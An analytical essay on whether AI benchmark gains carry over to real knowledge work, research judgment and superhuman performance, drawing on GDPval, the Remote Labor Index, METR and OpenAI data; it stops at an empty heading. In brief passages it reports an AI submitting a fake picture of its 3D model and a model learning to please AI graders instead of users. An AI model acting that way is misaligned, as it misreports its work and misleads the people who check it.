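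Readers who repeat a forecast's date can easily leave out its condition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030 without deliberate slowing, a 15% chance with it, and a 30% chance that the slowing happens. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 40%. Someone who quotes 50% as the overall chance is assuming, without saying so, that no deliberate slowing will happen.

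## Comparing test results with real knowledge work

AI's computing power and benchmark scores can rise every year without AI taking over much more office work. To see whether the gains carry over to real work, several groups have tested AI on paid work that people had done, and OpenAI and Google have published how often agents finish tasks for their own researchers. AI does worse on most of these measures than its benchmark scores suggest, but how much worse depends on what counts as success and who estimates how long a task takes.

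### Professional documents

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI's output with what experienced professionals produce in their ordinary work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid occupations whose tasks are mostly digital, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the product that the expert delivered, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

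For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the expert's product against the AI's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first test, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. GPT-5 won or tied 39%, and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Two equally good experts would each win or tie a little more than half the time, so Opus 4.1 was already close to parity in the autumn of 2025.

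The grades are noisy, though. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Other experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses for OpenAI preferred the AI's work in 23% of cases. They rated about 29% of the losing products unfit for use, including 3% they called catastrophic, a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Their most common verdict was that the AI's work was acceptable but the human's was better.

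The conditions also favoured AI. Graders considered 89% of the requests well specified, and the team excluded tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. In a separate experiment, the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where in the files to find a number. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled to work out the missing context.

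### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete projects, including 3D animations, building designs, video games and data analyses (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Freelancers had already done most of them for clients. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its product with the freelancer's. The product passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

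The best agent in the first test, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. About 18% of the AI products had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, all above the previous record of 4.2%. In eight months, the odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 (a score of 2.5%) to about 1 to 5 (15.8%). If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, agents would succeed on half the projects early in 2027.

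Some of the improvement, however, came from outside the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, the new tests added a second agent that examined each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while the other models had $50. An employer could buy the added reviewer too, so it doesn't make the scores misleading, but it does mean the next eight months may not bring another gain of the same size.

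The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

The two tests' different pass marks make the gap harder to explain. An RLI product passes if a client would accept it, whereas a GDPval product has to equal or beat an expert's. GPT-5 lost to the expert on 61% of GDPval tasks. If the second look at those losses is representative, about 29% of the losing products were unusable, or 18% of all its products. GPT-5 would therefore have met something like a client's standard on roughly four GDPval tasks in five. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that models reached a minimally sufficient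 standard on over 70% of text-based tasks.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the kind of work being tested. A typical GDPval task produces a single document or spreadsheet. RLI has far more design, video, audio and architecture, and many of its projects require several files that are consistent with one another. If a house changes shape between two drawings, the whole project fails, even if each drawing looks good. The few early successes on RLI were mainly in audio, images, report writing and code for simple charts.

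Agents also failed to check how their work looked, which hurt them on GDPval too. The PDFs that GPT-5 produced there often contained stray black squares. OpenAI then instructed the agent to convert each output to images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. RLI's reviewing agent applies the same idea to bigger projects.

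Task length explains less about AI performance than METR's results might suggest, since a short animation can be harder for an agent than a long report. RLI projects take longer than GDPval tasks, and on GDPval the models did best on tasks that take under two hours. But 新智元 reports that on RLI, the time a person needed did not predict which projects the agents could finish.

Neither test can estimate what share of knowledge work AI could do. GDPval leans towards documents, and RLI towards media and design. RLI's designers excluded back-end programming, one of AI's strongest areas, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. They also excluded tutoring and team projects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high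 score to show that AI could do a whole job.

### Tests closer to a job

Epoch AI has tried to get around this by testing AI on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which Epoch gave to six models. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch's researchers judged their work by the standards they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. In an earlier attempt, AI failed all the tasks that Epoch researcher Anson Ho took from his own job.

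That 65% is a share of the marking criteria, not of the tasks completed. On a similar test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 77.4% of the available credit but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The full-pass rate would matter more to an employer who needs the whole workflow done, while the partial-credit score would matter more to someone who plans to finish the work by hand.

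### OpenAI's and Google's own research tasks

A test with prepared files can't reproduce a workplace, where people write hurried requests and use software that only partly works. OpenAI has figures from its own workplace, where researchers give agents tasks all day. The company estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. According to OpenAI, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

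The rates vary greatly by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
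|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

It is surprising that the lowest rate is for a kind of programming, since programming is where AI does best on benchmarks and a program can often check whether code works. One plausible reason is that code for running models has to fit a large body of existing software and particular chips, a requirement that METR's self-contained tasks mostly lack. A model that can pass a programming test may still fail at programming work for a particular company.

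Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but for a single period, so it can't show a trend.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these data discredit forecasts based on METR's horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. He compares these lengths with the 80% horizons that METR's tests would probably show for current models, which he infers from the models' ECI scores. The inferred horizons are most of a workday, 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

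He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. This matters more to the forecast than the gap's current size. If the gap stays at 33 times, real work is five doublings behind the benchmark, so AI would still reach every task length, but about 18 months later at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend can't be used to predict when AI will complete real tasks of a given length.

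METR had expected part of the gap, because it bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own experts would take, one hour in those estimates could equal up to ten of METR's hours. Correcting by the full factor of ten would leave a gap of 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google, or six to seven months of progress. But ten is the top of METR's range, and correcting by a factor of three would leave OpenAI's gap at about a year of progress.

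The estimated task lengths are also uncertain. The experts who wrote GDPval's 220 public tasks put the median at five hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper that adds 83 harder tasks to the set, uses newer estimates in which the median for GDPval is 2.34 hours, less than half as long.

METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR runs automatic tests on tasks with clear instructions. In the method it described in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether a researcher's request had succeeded, and dropped the cases the agent couldn't decide. Some real requests are ambiguous or impossible. If a fifth of them were, no agent, however capable, would reach 80% success at any task length, and the 80% horizon would be zero. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for such requests and for broken tools, and says his conclusions still hold. A human colleague would also fail on some of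 these requests, so 80% may be a hard standard for people too.

### Whether the gap is widening

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates gives a rough check on Naam's claim about growth. The calculation places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
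|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Inside OpenAI, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would need 19 months to double at its rate of growth. Over the same seven months, a doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply a horizon by 3.8. The gap therefore widened on both measures, by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and almost 3 at 80%.

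The 80% result is fragile, though. Agents succeeded on less than half the tasks in both groups, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data to reach 80%. If the October rates had been 47% and 34%, each one point away from the published rate, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would be seven months instead of 19. The doubling time at 50% would barely change. OpenAI has tracked more than two ranges of task length, so an estimate from its full data would be steadier, but Naam's strongest claim still relies on the 80% horizon, which is less certain than the 50% one.

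At 50% success, the data support a milder version of his argument. AI is getting better at real research tasks quickly, though more slowly than on METR's suite. If the horizon kept doubling every five months, it would grow from 2.2 hours to a 2,000-hour working year in about 49 months, near the end of 2030. METR's fast trend, with the full tenfold allowance for expertise, reaches the same point around mid-2029.

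Changes in the requests could make that date too early or too late. Researchers tend to delegate more ambitious work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They also learn which tasks agents handle well and may send more of those, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. Based on the table of success rates, if a tenth of all tasks switched from writing code for running models (25%) to monitoring training runs (79%), average success would rise by 5.4 points. More than 40% of the tasks would have had to switch in this way to produce the whole 23-point rise, so a change in mix probably explains only part of it. Testing every new model on the same set of real requests would settle the question.

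### From finished tasks to output

Even when an agent does a task well, someone usually has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues work out what this does to the time saved. Suppose an expert asks the model for a product, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the product isn't good enough. The expected time is:

> M + R + (1 − w) H

Here M is the model's time on the task, R is the expert's time to review its work, H is the expert's time to do the task alone, and w is the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the total is about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as when working alone.

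The method saves time only if the win rate is above about 28%, which is the sum of the model's time and the review time, divided by the expert's time. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so it would have slowed the expert down. A model that won every time would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. If the expert used whatever GPT-5 produced without reviewing it, the work would go 90 times as fast. That larger speedup requires trusting the model enough to skip the review, and experts may be slow to trust even a better model if a few of its failures are dangerous, as with GPT-5. The calculation also leaves out the consequences of a catastrophic mistake.

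The same gap between activity and output appears inside OpenAI. In October, agents there ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the whole field since late 2024. So far, an elevenfold rise in agent work has come with, at most, modestly faster progress in the models. Some effect may appear later, because a model released in the autumn depends partly on research done before the rise.

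OpenAI's other measures are harder to interpret. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Fewer of them asked for help in an internal support channel, apparently because agents now answer many of their questions. This saves time for the people who used to answer, but it doesn't show that the research got better or faster.

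Surveys and measurements of programmers disagree in a similar way. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger uplift from AI than METR measured. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also use it for extra work they would never have done by hand, such as a one-off chart, which feels productive but adds less value than the length of the task suggests.

Adoption by firms is an even less direct measure of reasoning ability because of the diffusion gap, the delay between a technology becoming available and its widespread use. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. Rapid adoption is only slightly better evidence than slow adoption. For example, Anthropic's revenue growth shows that customers want its models, but not how much more they produce with them.

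GDPval excludes work that depends on a company's own software, unwritten knowledge or personal data, which is where firms would run into trouble. The first two are integration problems, which a firm can reduce by connecting the agent to its files and writing things down. Personal data is often a legal problem, and a hospital may have to keep an agent away from patient records even if the agent would read them more accurately than a doctor. US export controls also stopped the RLI test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects.

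The experiment with shortened GDPval requests comes closest to isolating reasoning, because it doesn't change trust or law. The shortened requests left out instructions such as how to approach the problem, which a capable newcomer could often work out from the files. GPT-5 scored lower on them than on the full requests, which is a fair sign of weaker reasoning about an unfamiliar situation. The model dates from 2025, so it is unclear how large this weakness is in current systems.

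## Testing whether gains extend to work that needs judgment

GPT-5's trouble with shortened requests is a small example of a wider reason to doubt that AI's gains extend to work that needs judgment. Most of the measured progress since 2024 is on tasks that a program or an answer key can check. But much of what people do at work, as Understanding AI notes, has unclear goals, and they often disagree about whether it succeeded. If AI kept improving only on checkable tasks, it could take over a lot of knowledge work and still need people to decide what was worth doing.

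### Why judgment is harder to train

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Code can be scored by running tests, which takes seconds, so a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. But it may take a year to score a choice of research direction, and two good scientists may disagree about what the score should be.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model picks good research directions 60% of the time, up from 50% for the old version. By the usual statistical standards, that takes about 200 outcomes. One-second tests would supply them in just over three minutes, but year-long projects would take 200 project-years. Training needs far more feedback than a single comparison does, and when a project fails, the developer can't tell from the failure alone which of its hundreds of decisions was the bad one.

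Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that models typically do worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof. Epoch AI likewise warns that the speed-up it measured since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check.

People learn judgment from slow, vague feedback. A scientist develops a sense for good problems over perhaps a few dozen projects, so that much feedback must be enough for some kind of learner. It is unclear whether current training methods can learn from so little.

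### Judging arguments without an answer key

Skill could carry over because the methods overlap. A model that has learned from mathematics to look for counterexamples and abandon a failing approach might do the same with a legal strategy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for this carryover. It studies conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. These questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by arguing.

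The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset is based on the premise that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. Each item pairs a text defending a position with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how central its target is and how well it attacks that target, and then give it an overall rating.

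One text offers an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique challenges the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs true amounts to saying that people ought to do what she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1.

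Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 overrated the bad critique, scoring it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while the experts gave it at most 0.1 and 0.2. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

The first experiments gave mixed evidence on transfer. Models that were more capable in general were also better at judging arguments, as we would expect if gains transfer. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, even though reinforcement learning had greatly improved that kind of reasoning in mathematics and code. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may use their thinking time better.

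The scores also have weaknesses. Critiques written by models were mostly poor, and the long ones that the team wrote were almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the style. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a high score partly measures agreement with her. Experts do seem to agree fairly well, at least on the published examples. Four of them rated a middling critique of approval voting between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. The dataset has since grown to 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, according to Epoch AI, and the headline score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts'.

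### Rewards from models, experts and long projects

Developers can have another model score judgment tasks instead of waiting for real-world results, and this is cheap enough to repeat millions of times. But the model in training learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong. If Opus 4 had been the grader, it would have taught another model to write critiques like the bad one about Aunt Dahlia. Mowshowitz thinks something similar has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, even when it isn't what the user meant. His evidence is his own impression and other users' reports, but it fits the Center for AI Safety's finding that AI judges greatly overstated how many freelance projects GPT-5.5 had completed.

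Experts make better graders but cost more. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short item in the LMCA dataset. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take about 167,000 hours, or about 83 people working full time for a year. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford that, but it would find it harder to recruit that many people whose judgment is worth copying. Their ratings would also teach the model what experts approve of, including what they get wrong.

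The remaining source is the outcomes of real projects. AI companies are unusually well placed to collect these because their own research constantly produces measurements. They can also make some judgments checkable by running experiments. For example, a developer could ask a model which of two changes to a training method will work better, run both, and reward the model if it predicted correctly. More judgment tasks become checkable as experiments get cheaper. This happens least for the work that Reed worries about, where success depends on how customers or voters respond and no company can rerun those events.

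### METR's November tests

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published tests of judgment relevant to AI research, alongside their longer software tasks. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations. This is hard because a good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters, and a model shouldn't be able to pass it by a trick. METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored the models' work. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

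Models are nevertheless improving at it. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can clear the bar and still be useless, probably because the bar marks a minimum quality and METR's researchers want more than that before they would spend time on an evaluation.

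In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task was probably LMCA, because METR (2026) had used that dataset two months earlier to evaluate Opus 5.5. The September evaluation also included a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Both tasks belong to AI research, but speedrun results are measured by time, while scores for arguments can only be compared with other people's opinions.

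Neither result can be extrapolated the way a time horizon can. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is one step on a coarse scale, and it gives no doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short. The tests also cover one field, and the judges in the evaluation task came from one organisation, so the results provide little evidence about judgment in medicine or management.

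### Research questions nobody had published

An agent could do all of a project's engineering without producing research that an expert in the field would accept. One test would be to give agents the question behind an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the result.

Using unpublished work keeps a model from remembering the answer. The original authors know best what a good answer needs, though they may favour their own approach. Such a test would need many papers. If agents were tested on five papers and failed on all of them, their true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so a small test would be better evidence about how agents fail than about how often.

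A similar test of Claude Mythos Preview used an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution rested on five key insights, according to *METR*, an online summary of METR's findings from before the model's release. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of the insights, test them and implement them. With only five insights, a gap of two could easily be chance, but finding four is impressive for a model or a person.

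In the same test, Mythos Preview lacked judgment about which of its ideas were good. It didn't test its hypotheses enough, and it drew overconfident conclusions. A model that produces many ideas, some of them excellent, is very useful to a researcher who can pick out the good ones, but much less useful working alone.

### Who supplied the ideas at OpenAI

In its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives the answers by team. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything done to the model afterwards.

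| Team | GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra, November |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People had all the central ideas | People had most of them, and developed some in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| Post-training | People had all of them | People had all of them |
| Safety monitoring | People had all of them | People had all of them |

One pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

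The first contributions came in pretraining, where success is unusually easy to measure by how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Post-training and safety depend much more on what people want from a model and what could go wrong. If skill on checkable tasks spreads to less checkable ones, the ideas should appear first where results are easiest to measure, as they did here. But this evidence comes from what a few researchers remember about two models, and the pretraining team may have used Codex more.

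The researchers aren't confident that people will keep this lead. One of them, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, still claims a better sense of which ideas deserve attention but isn't at all sure this will last long. Others complained that agents lack taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before scaling it up. TechRadar also reports that agents struggle to plan experiments and that seemingly finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct.

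OpenAI's September data suggest the same thing. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings, and high-level planning was rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But the data only cover what researchers ask agents to do, and agents may be capable of more. Scientists who enjoy choosing research questions have little reason to delegate that choice, even if agents could make it.

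All of this is OpenAI's account of its own work. Its researchers may also overstate their contribution, since an idea that occurs to someone while reading an agent's results will usually feel like their own. OpenAI concludes that "humans are still central to AI development", and its evidence supports that for 2026.

### Measuring research taste

Research taste is the ability to tell, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth the effort. It matters most when experiments are expensive. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year. If its researchers choose ideas that work one time in five, it gets 20 successes. An AI system whose ideas work one time in ten would get 10, and would need twice the computing power to match them. Having more ideas doesn't help unless the system can discard the bad ones without running a large experiment on each, which also takes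 taste.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure experimental research taste, and scores above the trend. One OpenAI employee called the result shocking and no longer expects taste to be the bottleneck in AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz is more doubtful. He thinks the benchmark may test designing experiments more than choosing them, cites the independent researcher Gwern on serious problems with it, and suspects that some of the score comes from leaked answers. He also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If a lack of taste were a hard limit, it ought to have appeared there, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check.

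In a more direct test, researchers and an AI system would each choose experiments from the same pool of proposals, and the company would run both selections with the same amount of computing power. People who didn't know who had chosen which experiments would then compare the results. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one would take about 200 experiments on each side. That is too expensive with the largest models but feasible with small ones, although an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. The test would measure how well each side chooses among existing proposals, which is easier than thinking of a new question.

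Asking experts to rate proposals is quicker, and METR's evaluation task is a version of this method. But experts can reject an unusual idea that would have worked, and so give a poor score to a system with better taste than their own.

### Results that would move the forecast

Any single test here is weak, so a forecaster should decide beforehand which combination of results would count. These are reasonable choices for the next two generations of models:

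| Test | The gap is closing | The gap is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation design | Staff adopt some AI designs for their own use | Designs clear the bar, but staff still use none |
| Rating arguments | Models agree with experts as closely as experts agree with each other | Scores stay below that while horizons keep doubling |
| Sources of ideas | Post-training and safety teams credit models with central ideas | Only pretraining does |
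| Choosing experiments | AI choices succeed as often as people's for the same computing power | AI needs several times as much |
| Unpublished questions | Original authors accept the results on a large set of papers | They accept the engineering and reject the research |

The pattern across rows matters more than any single row. If models improved only on LMCA, the most likely reason would be that developers had trained them on similar arguments, and the gain would be little evidence that they had become better at choosing experiments. It would be a worse sign if AI graders gave higher scores but experts did not, because that would mean training had taught models to impress the AI graders.

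At the end of 2026, most of the evidence falls in the right-hand column. The exceptions are the pretraining team's experience with Codex and the improvement in METR's evaluation task, both of which are recent. They make a permanent gap doubtful, but they don't establish how fast the gap is closing, so a forecaster who expects it to close by a particular year needs other evidence for the rate. Any test used to settle the question should be new when the models take it, because once a judgment task becomes well known, developers can hire experts to write thousands of training examples of it.

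## Checking whether progress continues past the best humans

Experts set the standard in the tests of judgment, and models still mostly fall short of it. On many tasks that a program can check, models have caught up with experts. Once a trend reaches the top of the human range, it could stop, slow down or carry on.

Most measures used so far can't show whether AI progress continues past the best humans, because they depend on people who can do the work. METR sets a task's length by timing people who finish it, so a task that nobody can finish has no length. Benchmark answer keys are written by people who know the answers, so a perfect score shows only that a system matched those people. To measure progress beyond that, a forecaster needs results that can be verified even if no person could have produced them, such as a won game, a computer-checked proof or a prediction that came true.

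### Chess and Go

Chess programs kept improving as they reached and then passed the level of the best humans. In 1967 Mac Hack entered human tournaments and played like an ordinary club member. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The highest rating any person has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer lists. Human and computer ratings aren't strictly comparable, but on either scale a 400-point lead means scoring about ten times as much as the opponent.

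Go shows more clearly where the extra strength came from. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned from expert human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also trained a copy of the network on human games. The copy predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

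| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without looking ahead | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, after 40 days | 5,185 |

The rating gap between the last two versions implies that the older one would win about one game in 4,000. Search, or trying out possible moves and replies before choosing, accounts for more than 2,000 of AlphaGo Zero's rating points. Without it, the network would probably have lost to Lee. This was possible in Go because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly, every game has a winner, and a program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

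A superhuman player can still have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won over 97% of its games against KataGo by tricking it into misjudging whether a large group of stones was safe, though the program itself lost to human amateurs. A strong amateur who learned the trick won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

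### The argument for a human ceiling

The case that language models will level off near human performance starts from their first stage of training, on human text:

1. A model gets the best possible training score when its predictions match what people actually write.
2. Nobody whose writing is in the data reasons better than the best people do.
3. Better training therefore brings a model closer to human reasoning, and at most to the level of its best authors.

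The last step is weak because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook states that 9,991 is the product of two primes, then names them as 97 and 103. The author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the next words has to find the factors. Similarly, scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, while a model has to work out the result from the description.

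Imitation can also remove mistakes. People make different mistakes, so a model that gives the most common answer avoids many of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that a model trained only on records of chess games can sometimes play better than any of the players it learned from. But averaging out mistakes doesn't produce ideas that none of the players had.

The stronger reply is that, after the first stage, developers can train a model on its own successes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a program can check whether a proof is correct. The chance of finding at least one correct proof is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99.3% in 5,000. Training the model on the proofs it finds then brings harder theorems within reach. Because nobody needs to know the answer at any point, human ability does not limit this process.

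This works only if the checker is very reliable. Suppose one attempted proof in 1,000 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100. Then 1,000 attempts produce about one correct proof and ten false ones that pass the check, and more attempts add both kinds in the same proportion. For a legal strategy or a business plan, the checker is a person or another model, and one mistake in 100 would be an excellent record for either. So if this reply to the ceiling argument is right, AI should pass the best humans earliest in fields such as mathematics, where checking is most reliable.

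### From exam problems to open ones

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. The best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. The problems come from many specialities, so probably no single mathematician could match that score, but somebody already knew the answer to each problem.

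Models began solving notable open problems, which have no answer key, before they had finished the benchmark. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

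In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their smooth solutions can break down after a finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's result covers the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company wrote the whole argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the work reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel.

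People were close to the same result. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in the release and Understanding AI counted 706. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if every result is correct, the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried. If it tried 50,000, the release shows only the problems that suited it, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how it would do on a problem that someone else picked.

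### The Riemann hypothesis

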